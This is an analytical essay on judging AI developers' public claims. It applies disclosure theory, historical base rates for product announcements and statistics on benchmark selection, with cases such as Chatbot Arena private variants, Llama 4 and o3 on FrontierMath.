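In models of verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can check whatever the sender reveals. Downloadable weights are the clearest example in AI, since programmers would soon expose any false claim about the model.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Most of what AI developers publish falls between them. If a company reports a benchmark score for a closed model that customers can use, outsiders can repeat the test, though perhaps not with the same settings. They can't repeat it if the model is internal, but a false score might still damage the company's reputation or lead to a lawsuit.

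Even fully verifiable information covers only what the developer chose to release. V3's weights, for instance, could not show whether DeepSeek had a better unreleased model.

### Why silence should reveal weakness

If developers can prove their quality at no cost, outsiders should in theory be able to treat silence as a sign of weakness. Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each developer wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible. If outsiders rate every silent developer at 50, the average, any developer above 50 does better by publishing. The remaining silent developers then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average falls to 12.5, and the process continues until every developer above zero has published.

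Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In one model in Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. The same reasoning works fairly well for AI when a test is cheap and standard and everyone knows the developer has run it. If a company releases a new coding model without its score on a coding benchmark that all its rivals report, the score was probably poor.

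### Why it often fails to

Disclosure usually costs something. A developer may have to pay for an independent test, or reveal methods that rivals can copy. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. Zhu's slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, explain that a manager publishes only news good enough to clear a threshold, which falls when disclosure costs less. Suppose publishing costs the equivalent of 10 rating points. A developer of quality *t* gets *t* − 10 if it publishes. If everyone below *t* stays silent, the silent developers average *t*/2. A developer at the cut-off does equally well either way, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2 and *t* = 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, and their average is 10. Silence still means weakness, but outsiders can no longer tell a developer at 19 from one at 1.

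Zhu adds that disclosing a figure may hurt a company less as time passes, which could help explain why companies report some figures late. DeepSeek disclosed how much computing power it used for R1's reasoning training only in September 2025, after rivals had had eight months to study the model. The delay fits this explanation, though the requirements of peer review may be a simpler one.

Outsiders also learn less from silence when they do not know whether the developer has anything to disclose, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. If the result is bad, he says nothing, and buyers cannot tell him from a seller with no result. Suppose half of all developers have not run a certain test, and publishing is free. Those with no result have an average quality of 50, which raises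 the average of the silent group enough that any developer with a result below about 41 does better by staying silent. Even if only one developer in ten has no result, the cut-off is about 24. A company can therefore protect itself by being vague about which tests it runs.

The strongest developers may also have reasons to hide. Suppose publishing again costs 10 points, but developers above 80 stay silent because they fear that rivals will copy them or that regulators will intervene. The silent group now consists of everyone below the cut-off *t*, with an average of *t*/2, and everyone from 80 to 100, with an average of 90. The developer at the cut-off is indifferent when

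*t* − 10 = (*t* × *t*/2 + 20 × 90) / (*t* + 20).

This simplifies to *t*² + 20*t* − 4,000 = 0, so *t* is about 54 and the silent average is about 44. The strong developers' silence improves the reputation of all silent developers, so many middling ones no longer find it worth paying to publish.

| Situation | Who stays silent | Average quality of silent developers | Chance that a silent developer is above 80 |
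|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing costs 10 points | Those below 20 | 10 | 0% |
| Publishing is free, but half have no result | Those with no result, and those with a result below 41 | 41 | 14% |
| Publishing costs 10 points, and those above 80 hide | Those below 54 and those above 80 | 44 | 27% |

In the last situation, a rating of 44 is correct on average but badly wrong for many individual developers. The weaker silent developers average 27, the stronger ones average 90, and none are between 54 and 80. Among all developers, 20% are above 80, and the share is slightly higher among silent ones. These figures depend on the level above which strong developers stay silent, which outsiders cannot observe. If strong developers stayed silent only above 90, the silent average would be about 36.

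*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models one reason why strong developers might withhold warnings. In the model, a laboratory has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps defenders, for instance by prompting them to repair vulnerable software. But a rival may infer from it that the laboratory has made progress, and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more if that happens, so it keeps quiet more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others.

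In Ding's example, an outsider also learns little from silence. The chance that the laboratory is advanced starts at 22%. A warning raises it to 60%, but silence lowers it only to about 20%, because most laboratories have no such evidence and most of those that do say nothing. Ding chose the numbers for illustration, so they are not estimates of how real companies behave.

In Ding's example, a confidential channel for warning defenders of dangers would increase total reporting, but about a third of the advanced laboratories that report would use it, and outsiders would never see their reports. A laboratory can also gain by publishing its progress instead of hiding it, if it is so far ahead that the news would make a rival give up. Other models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), assume that rivals see a developer's internal capabilities only after a delay, so the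 developer can build a larger lead before they can respond.

### When a developer warns its rivals

Warnings of danger are hard to judge because the developer may want its rivals to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, probably a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines this problem with two competing laboratories. Each laboratory has a private early-warning system and decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence of danger.

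One result is a "hysteresis trap", in which both laboratories fear losing their place in the race and so require too high a level of risk before they will act. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce coordinated action. The other result is that a laboratory can undermine trust in all the evidence it shares by selecting evidence that makes a danger look more severe. A warning can be as credible as possible only if the rival is close to verifying it for itself.

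Selective reporting gives a rival less reason to trust an alarming result. Suppose a test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if a model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe, and the rival initially sees a 10% chance of danger. An alarming result from a single test, announced in advance, raises that to 40%. But if the laboratory may have run the test ten times and reported only the worst result, even a safe model would produce at least one alarm about 65% of the time, so the reported alarm raises the probability of danger only to about 15%. A rival that could soon repeat the test on a similar model would not have to guess how many runs the laboratory had left out.

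Outside analysts are usually less able than rival laboratories to verify a warning, but they can watch how those rivals react. Ding cites OpenAI's account of how it launched an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Diverting researchers and computing power takes them away from other work, so such a reaction shows that well-informed competitors took the rumour seriously, though not that it was true. A competitor's actions may also have other causes. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious software vulnerabilities, OpenAI expanded its programme giving selected users access to its cybersecurity tools. Ding points out that this programme had existed since February, and that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement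 changed OpenAI's release plans.

Ding also finds that a warning can be reassuring because the laboratory loses something by publishing it. If the laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too, it will not accept that loss unless it expects the warning to reduce that risk overall. This inference is weaker if the laboratory also gains publicity or subsidies by warning. A warning from a company that is about to sell shares therefore needs more independent support than the same warning from one with nothing to gain.

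### Ranking statements by evidential weight

The list below ranks statements from hardest to easiest to fake, but the details of a particular case can change the order.

| What the developer provides | What happens if it is misleading | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Outsiders can discover it within days | How the developer built the model, and whether it has a better one |
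| A test result for a closed model that customers can use | Outsiders can discover much of it by repeating the test | Which other results the developer left out |
| A multi-year computing contract that it cannot cancel | The developer may lose billions | Whether its expectations are realistic |
| An admission that makes its product look worse | The developer loses sales or prestige for nothing | Whether the admission helps it with another audience |
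| A test result for an internal model | The developer may lose credibility later | How it ran the test and chose the result |
| A chief executive's forecast | Usually nothing | Whether the executive believes it, and why |

DeepSeek's statement that its $5.576 million figure excluded earlier research was an admission of this kind, because it made the number less impressive. Silence has no fixed place in the ranking, because its meaning depends on what the developer would gain or lose by speaking.

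The theory behind the ranking is least reliable when people sincerely believe their own exaggerations. An executive who overrates her company will sign the $10 billion contract because she expects it to be profitable. Costly signals deter people who are bluffing but not people who are overconfident. They may even favour the overconfident, since the most optimistic of several equally capable companies will tend to sign the largest contract. An analyst should treat a costly act as evidence of what the company believes, and then consider whether the company is in a good position to know. A developer knows much more about what its internal model can do this month than about what customers will pay in four years. If the person making the decision is spending other people's money, the cost is weaker evidence even of belief.

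People are also less calculating than the models assume. Experiments like those surveyed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) have often found that senders of cheap talk tell the truth more than theory predicts. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found in laboratory experiments on disclosure that many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. If a developer expects readers to make that mistake, it can leave out mediocre results as well as terrible ones, so an omitted score may not be as bad as the unravelling argument implies.

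Finally, cheap talk can be true and worth following up. Liang Wenfeng gave up nothing when he said in 2023 that DeepSeek planned to share most of its results. But analysts could learn from his remark where better evidence might appear, and by May 2024 they could download DeepSeek's V2 model and test it.

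## What earlier technology industries suggest about announcements

If a company says in June that it will release a product by December, an analyst has nothing to download or test yet, but can still check how often similar promises came true. That frequency is a base rate, and the group of past promises used to calculate it is a comparison class. A base rate is often the best basis for a prior, which is the probability the analyst starts with before looking at the details of the new claim.

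An announced product may never appear, arrive late, or do less than its maker promised. A single failure rate would count a fraud and a three-month delay alike, so it helps to estimate the rate of each kind of failure separately.

### Late and missing products

Vaporware is a product that a company announces long before it is ready, and perhaps never releases. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% ran more than three months late. Bayus later analysed Microsoft's record for Redmond magazine's *Microsoft Math* (2005). On average, Microsoft's desktop operating systems came out 10 months late and its server systems just over a year late. Microsoft dominated the industry at the time, so a developer's size and wealth do not guarantee that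 it will meet its release dates.

Kickstarter, a website where people pay for products that nobody has made yet, gives another measure. *Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2014) examined 381 design and technology projects that had promised delivery before July 2012. Only 24.9% had delivered on time, and 33% had not delivered yet. Three projects had issued refunds and 11 had apparently stopped answering their backers, so only 3.6% had clearly failed. Projects that raised ten times their goal were half as likely to deliver at any given time as those that only just reached it. CNNMoney interviewed the teams behind the 50 best-funded projects of 2012 and heard about manufacturing problems, changes of scale and unexpected certification rules, but found no evidence of deliberate overpromising.

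Mollick later surveyed 47,188 backers for *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter* and estimated that about 9% of funded projects never delivered, with a possible range of 5% to 14%. AVC's *The Kickstarter Fulfillment Report* (2015), a blog post by an investor in Kickstarter, adds that 65% of rewards arrived "on time", compared with 24.9% in the 2014 paper. The method may explain the difference, because research assistants checked each project against its promised date in the earlier study, while the survey relied on backers, who may forget or forgive a short delay. The type of product does not explain it, since the 2014 paper found almost the same rate (23.4%) for projects in categories such as film, food and theatre. The 2014 count is the better one for anyone who has to act on a promised date, because it is stricter.

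There is less evidence about what happens to whole technologies. The research company Gartner popularised the "hype cycle", in which expectations rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and slowly recover as people find practical uses. In August 2024 The Economist estimated that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through all the stages, and that about six in ten of those that fell into the trough did not recover. These estimates depend on how Gartner's analysts chose and placed the technologies, but they do not support the common assurance that a disappointing technology will recover.

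### Why companies announce too early

In August 1964, IBM described a very fast computer that it later sold as the System/360 Model 91. Control Data, a much smaller company, was already selling its own fast machine, the 6600. IBM did not deliver its first Model 91 until October 1967, and Control Data complained that customers had put off buying the 6600 while they waited for IBM's machine. Control Data sued IBM in 1968 and settled in 1973.

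The US government brought its own antitrust case against IBM in January 1969. Among other things, it accused the company of announcing models it knew it was unlikely to finish on time. The government dropped the case in 1982, so the court never ruled on the accusation. Franklin Fisher, an economist who had testified for IBM, and two colleagues argued that only a deliberate falsehood could harm competition, and that concern for their reputations would keep companies from telling one.

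Bayus, Jain and Rao concluded that some software companies announced products too early on purpose, to discourage competitors. Economic models suggest which companies have most to gain from this. In *Vaporware* (2008), an early announcement stops customers from buying a rival's product, but it also stops them from buying the company's own current one. The tactic therefore helps only a company with a small market share whose new product would be much better than the existing one. Another paper called *Vaporware*, by Levy, finds that companies whose upgrades will be ready early announce them truthfully, while those whose upgrades will come later give false dates. In *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, even an established company prefers to announce its real plans if it can forecast its market well and gains a lot when customers know what is coming.

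If these models apply to AI, an analyst should be most suspicious of a date from a developer that has few customers and is far from finishing. The motive is probably weaker than it was for IBM, since customers who pay by the month can use a rival's model while they wait. Missing a date is also costly. In a 1997 study of 101 companies that missed product deadlines, Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal found that announcing the delay reduced a company's market value by 5.25% on average.

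### Self-driving cars

In 2015, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called self-driving "almost...a solved problem", and two years later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it could be achieved "right now". *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) gives both statements as examples of hype. Several companies also attached dates to their promises.

| Promise | What happened |
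|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2015: full autonomy in about two years | Tesla opened a small robotaxi (driverless taxi) service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Ford, August 2016: a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021 | Ford never released it, and its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, November 2017: robotaxis in large cities in 2019 | Its Cruise subsidiary began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding them in 2024 |
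| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 new cars within a few years, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 |
| Tesla, April 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |

Ford never brought its car to market, Tesla's service launched years late, and Waymo's works but is much smaller than planned. Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week, or about 57,000 a day, which is about 6% of the million a day it had projected.

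One reason for the delays is that a demonstration reveals little about rare errors. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles. It will complete a 20-mile demonstration without one about 98% of the time, but a fleet that drives a million miles a week would make about 1,000 such mistakes every week. Engineers then have to find and fix many kinds of error, each rarer than the last. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) presents the same problem if nobody checks its work and its mistakes are serious.

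Sceptics also made mistakes. Thais wrote in 2024 that companies had tested only a handful of prototypes on public roads, and that safe, reliable autonomous vehicles were "beyond the immediate horizon". By then, Waymo had been carrying passengers without a driver for more than three years. An analyst who discounted every announcement because of Tesla's record would have missed Waymo's progress.

### IBM's Watson for Oncology

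Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, did reach hospitals. IBM developed it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Doctors at Manipal Hospitals in India compared its recommendations with their own decisions for 638 breast cancer patients and found that the two matched in 93% of cases. At a South Korean hospital, its recommendations matched the doctors' decisions in only about 49% of colon cancer cases.

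Neither figure measured whether Watson helped patients. A program that always agreed with the doctors would add nothing to their decisions, and if it disagreed, its advice might be better or worse than theirs. To find out, researchers would have needed to compare the health of patients treated with and without Watson.

In July 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson for Oncology, a program that hospitals had bought. The documents also indicated that IBM and its partners had trained the program on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022. The case shows why a product's sale or use is weak evidence that it does what its maker promised.

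### False claims and US enforcement

US authorities have acted against companies for various false AI claims. In April 2025, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They said he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere processed them manually. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero.

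More often, the product existed but did less than its advertising promised. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against DoNotPay for selling what it called a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when it had scored 53% on general writing in an independent test. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI.

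Regulators can also reverse enforcement actions. The FTC ordered Rytr, a writing tool, to stop offering a service that generated customer reviews, but set the order aside in December 2025 after the Trump administration asked it to review cases that might burden AI innovation.

These cases do not show how common false claims are, because regulators choose whom to pursue and nobody has counted the honest claims. The companies were also mostly small sellers of applications, not frontier developers. Penalties of a few hundred thousand dollars would hardly deter a company that could raise millions with a false claim, so the risk of a fine does little to make companies' claims credible.

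### Turning a rate into a prior

Suppose a developer says in June that by December 31 it will release an agent that can close a company's monthly accounts without human help. Before reading the rest of the announcement, an official wants to know how likely this is.

The Kickstarter survey suggests that about 91% of promised products eventually appear. Of the software products that Bayus, Jain and Rao studied, 53% were no more than three months late. No comparable study has measured how often a product does everything its maker promised, so the analyst has to assume a figure, say 70%.

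| What the official wants to predict | Calculation | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| The developer eventually releases the agent | 0.91 | 91% |
| It does so by March 31, three months after the promised date | 0.91 × 0.53 | 48% |
| It does so by March 31, and the agent can do the job | 0.91 × 0.53 × 0.7 | 34% |
| It does so by December 31, and the agent can do the job | 0.249 × 0.7 | 17% |

The last row uses the strict on-time rate from Mollick's 2014 paper, which already accounts for projects that never delivered. The assumed 70% is the weakest number. Changing it to 50% would lower the third row to 24%, and changing it to 90% would raise it to 43%. The calculation also treats lateness and poor performance as unrelated, although a company may meet its date by releasing an unfinished product.

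The same announcement thus gives priors from 17% to 91%, depending on what the official counts as the announcement coming true. A 17% chance might be enough for an accounting regulator to start writing new rules if that takes a year, but it is too low to justify a company dismissing its accountants.

The developer's own record is a narrower comparison class, but it usually contains few promises. Suppose the developer has fully kept four of its last five dated promises. An analyst could treat the general rate of 34% as if it came from ten earlier promises, of which 3.4 were kept. Adding the developer's own promises gives 7.4 out of 15, or 49%. The number ten is a judgement, and a smaller number would give more weight to the developer's record. The analyst should ideally choose the class and its weight before reading the announcement closely, because it is easy to find a class that supports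 a conclusion one has already reached. The analyst should then adjust this initial estimate up or down using evidence about the particular agent.

### Where the comparison fails

Many AI claims differ from these older promises because outsiders can test them immediately. The Centre for Future Generations notes that AI products can reach millions of people through existing networks, without new physical installations. Rivals also copy one another quickly. DeepSeek, for example, roughly matched OpenAI's o1-preview within about ten weeks. When competitors can reproduce a result that soon, a developer has little time to benefit from a false claim.

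In mathematics, a historical rate can be a very poor guide. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were settled in that time. At that rate, the chance that a given problem is solved in six months is 1 − 2^(−0.5/100), or about 0.35%, so one would expect about 0.35 solutions from 100 problems.

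*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them and found that AI systems and people had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the second half of 2026. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025, and about 90 times the number expected from the half-life. The solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee proved in November with internal models. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) quotes a wider count from the same analysis, in which 95 of the top 300 problems were resolved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI.

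A base rate is reliable only while the process that produced it stays the same. The old rate described how fast human mathematicians worked, so it stopped applying when AI systems began to do much of the work.

The count of 32, however, measures progress in mathematics, not how often developers' claims are true. An OpenAI release in October 2026 is more useful for judging their accuracy. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. Four days later it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so more than 99% of the results still stood. An analyst who applied the 34% prior to each result would have expected only about 126 to be right.

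Even here, the details of the claim matter. OpenAI said its model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and had settled special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 were about 9% of those attempted. Although nearly all the proofs held up, a reader who heard only that the model had solved 372 open problems would have overestimated both how many it fully solved and how reliable it was.

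Checking can also be very fast. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, on a Sunday afternoon in July, and that the result had been verified by the time mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

People who relied on their experience of hype were slow to recognise AI's progress in mathematics. A journalist with 25 years' experience wrote in Quanta Magazine that when he began a story on the subject in autumn 2025, he expected AI to have only a limited effect on mathematics, partly because he was used to technology companies exaggerating. His reporting changed his mind. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) says few mathematicians had expected the models to do so well at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

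The sceptics did have recent evidence for their view. In December 2025, people began posting AI-generated solutions to problems set by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Dahlgren recalls in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* that the first few were soon found in earlier publications. By January, AI systems were producing new proofs. An analyst who concluded in December that such claims were usually rediscoveries would have been relying on an outdated rediscovery rate within weeks.

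### Which AI claims the old rates fit

The older industries are a better guide to promises about the future than to claims about what a model can do now.

| Kind of AI claim | Closest comparison | How well the old rates fit |
|---|---|---|
| A product will be released by a certain date | Software announced in advance | Fairly well for lateness, though AI developers release products more often |
| A new chip, robot or data centre will be ready by a certain date | Crowdfunded hardware, IBM's Model 91 | Well, because manufacturing and construction still cause delays |
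| AI will work unsupervised where mistakes are dangerous | Self-driving cars, Watson for Oncology | Well for lateness and scale, but poorly for whether it will ever work |
| A little-known company's product relies on AI | Enforcement cases | There is no rate, so the analyst should check that the AI exists |
| A model that customers can already use has a certain ability | Recent tests of similar models | Poorly, and a direct test is better |
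| A model has produced a proof or another result that outsiders can check | Mathematical results from 2026 | Very poorly, because nearly all the recent results held up |

Forecasts of general ability, such as a prediction that AI will do most office work by 2028, are harder to judge as too early or too late. The history of self-driving cars suggests that such dates are too early, but forecasts of benchmark scores and mathematical results have mostly been too cautious. Office work is like mathematics when a computer or a colleague can check the result quickly, and more like driving when a rare mistake is serious and hard to notice. An analyst could therefore divide the forecast by type of task, and expect delays in payroll or legal filings even if AI takes over much of the programming on time.

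## Checking how a benchmark score was selected

When a developer claims "our model scored 81% on this coding test", the number is usually accurate, but the developer chose it over results from other tests, versions or settings. The failure rates of older industries are little help with such a claim, but an analyst can estimate how much the choice matters by asking five questions about a results table.

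| Question | Where to look | If the developer doesn't say |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests are missing? | The developer's last launch, and its rivals' latest ones | Assume the missing scores were unimpressive |
| Which version of the model produced the score? | Footnotes, and the exact model name on any leaderboard | Wait for a score from the released version |
| How many attempts and how much computing did each answer have? | Notes on settings, such as an effort level | Treat the score as the best the developer could get at any cost |
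| Which rivals did the developer choose, and at what settings? | Rivals' release dates and their own published scores | Compare the model with its own predecessor instead |
| Could the questions have been in the training data? | When the questions became public, and who owns them | Give more weight to newer or private tests |

Readers can rarely find a second source for a benchmark score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that collects published test results, covers 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. In 98.2% of them, only one party had reported a score.

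### Missing tests and missing rivals

Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its main rival, so each has an even chance of winning any test. A developer that runs five tests and publishes them all will show five wins only 3% of the time. If it runs twelve and publishes only five wins, it can show the same result 81% of the time. The difference is smaller in practice because benchmarks overlap, and a model that wins one coding test will often win another.

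An analyst can look for missing tests by comparing the developer's results table with its previous one and with its rivals' latest ones. A test that the developer has dropped since its previous table deserves particular attention, although there may be a good reason, such as all the leading models scoring close to 100%.

Developers also choose which models to compare theirs with. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it called the model "the best multimodal model in its class" (a multimodal model handles images as well as text), and Meta itself decided which models belonged in that class. In the launch text, which Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta said that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither was a reasoning model, although OpenAI had been selling one, o1, for months.

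### Attempts, computing and settings

A developer may count a problem as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, five attempts raise its score to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If instead it always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, its score stays at 30% however many attempts it gets. A reader therefore can't convert between single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores without more information. The higher score is fair for a programmer whose software can automatically pick out the attempt that works, but misleading for someone who needs the first answer to be right.

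Scores for AI agents also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and lets it act repeatedly. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalysed results for 17 models and six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computing tasks. The leaderboard's error margins reflected only repeated runs of the same tasks. Of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, four had margins that did not overlap. Once Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the margins overlapped for all 16. A model's score typically shifted by about 3.5 points depending on how well the model suited a particular harness.

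A lead of two or three points means little if the developer tested its own model in a harness built for that model and copied the rival's score from elsewhere.

### How much the best of several scores exaggerates

Every score contains some luck, because other questions or other voters would have given a slightly different result. The standard deviation measures the typical size of that luck. If a developer tests several equally good variants of a model and publishes the highest score, it will usually publish a lucky one. The expected exaggeration is

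E[max(Z₁, …, Z_N)] × σ,

where *N* is the number of variants, σ is the standard deviation of a single score, and each Z is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term is about 1.5 for ten variants and 2.0 for 27.

On a test of 500 questions, the score of a model that gets about 80% right has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. If the scores of ten equally good variants were independent, the best would be about 2.8 points too high on average. The exaggeration is smaller in practice because the variants answer the same questions, and an easy set helps them all. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the exaggeration falls by half, to 1.4 points.

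The same thing happens on a public leaderboard even if nobody hides a result, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a leaderboard on which 173 models had attempted 500 programming tasks. They estimated that the 79.2% score shared by the top two models was 0.9 points too high, and they could not reliably tell the top 13 models apart. Seven of the 13 rises in the record score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. One rise of that size is weak evidence of progress, though several together can add up to a real improvement.

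### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores on a scale like chess Elo ratings. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and one 10 points ahead should win about 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models under invented names. In March, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they found 27 private Meta variants, or 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could see how each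 variant scored and publish only the best.

Several of the authors worked for Cohere, an AI company with models on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they began investigating after one of their own models appeared in fewer contests than proprietary models did. Their interest as competitors is a reason to check how they interpreted the data, but the leaderboard's operators did not dispute the count of 27 in their written reply.

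The researchers also submitted their own private variants. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Luck alone explains that gap, since each score had an error margin of about 20 points. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and that gap probably reflects some real difference in quality.

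Singh and colleagues also found that the site gave some developers more data than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. The site had completely or almost completely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, but officially listed only 47 as retired. Such removals can distort a ranking if visitors' questions later change, because a removed model's old results no longer show how it compares with the others.

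### The leaderboard's reply and its new rules

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the organisation behind the site, rejected several of the findings. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere itself test nine models since January 2025.

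Part of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said open models accounted for 40.9%. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from models that are only open-weight (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The more important disagreement was about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen its spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

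Messing's estimates, made with public voting data, support LMArena on this point. The best of 27 variants would gain 45 points with about 163 votes each, but only about 10 with 3,464 votes, the median for a newly launched model. These figures imply standard deviations of about 22.5 and 5 points. The formula then gives the gain for other numbers of variants:

| Equally good variants tested | Gain with 163 votes each | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,464 votes each |
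|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 35 points | 14 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 45 points | 18 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 51 points | 20 points | 11 points |

Picking the highest scorer among equally good variants can thus change a model's rank when several rivals are within a few points, but it cannot make a mediocre model look outstanding. Picking among variants that differ in quality can raise the score much further. LMArena defends this practice as a way for developers to find their best model, which is reasonable as long as they release the variant they chose.

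LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 18, 2025 Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive to reduce the effect of any early luck. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended.

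They had also asked Arena to publish every private variant's score and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Developers may still test several unreleased variants, and Arena sends them the results privately after at least 1,000 votes.

### The Llama 4 that Meta did not release

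When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, it reported a score of 1,417 on the LMArena leaderboard for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download. After complaints, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By April 12, the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

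Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, in The Decoder, reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

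An analyst who asked which version had produced the score could have found the problem on launch day, because the answer was in Meta's own sentence. But the 32nd place did not show that Llama 4 was useless. The Decoder noted that differences between scores were often marginal, and that an older Qwen model ranked above widely used models from Anthropic. The leaderboard measures which answers visitors prefer, so a model can rank low and still be good at programming.

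Arena now requires developers that want a score listed before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ. This rule would have covered a case like Meta's only if Meta had used the pre-release listing option.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, before releasing o3, OpenAI announced that the model had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that that version scored about 10%.

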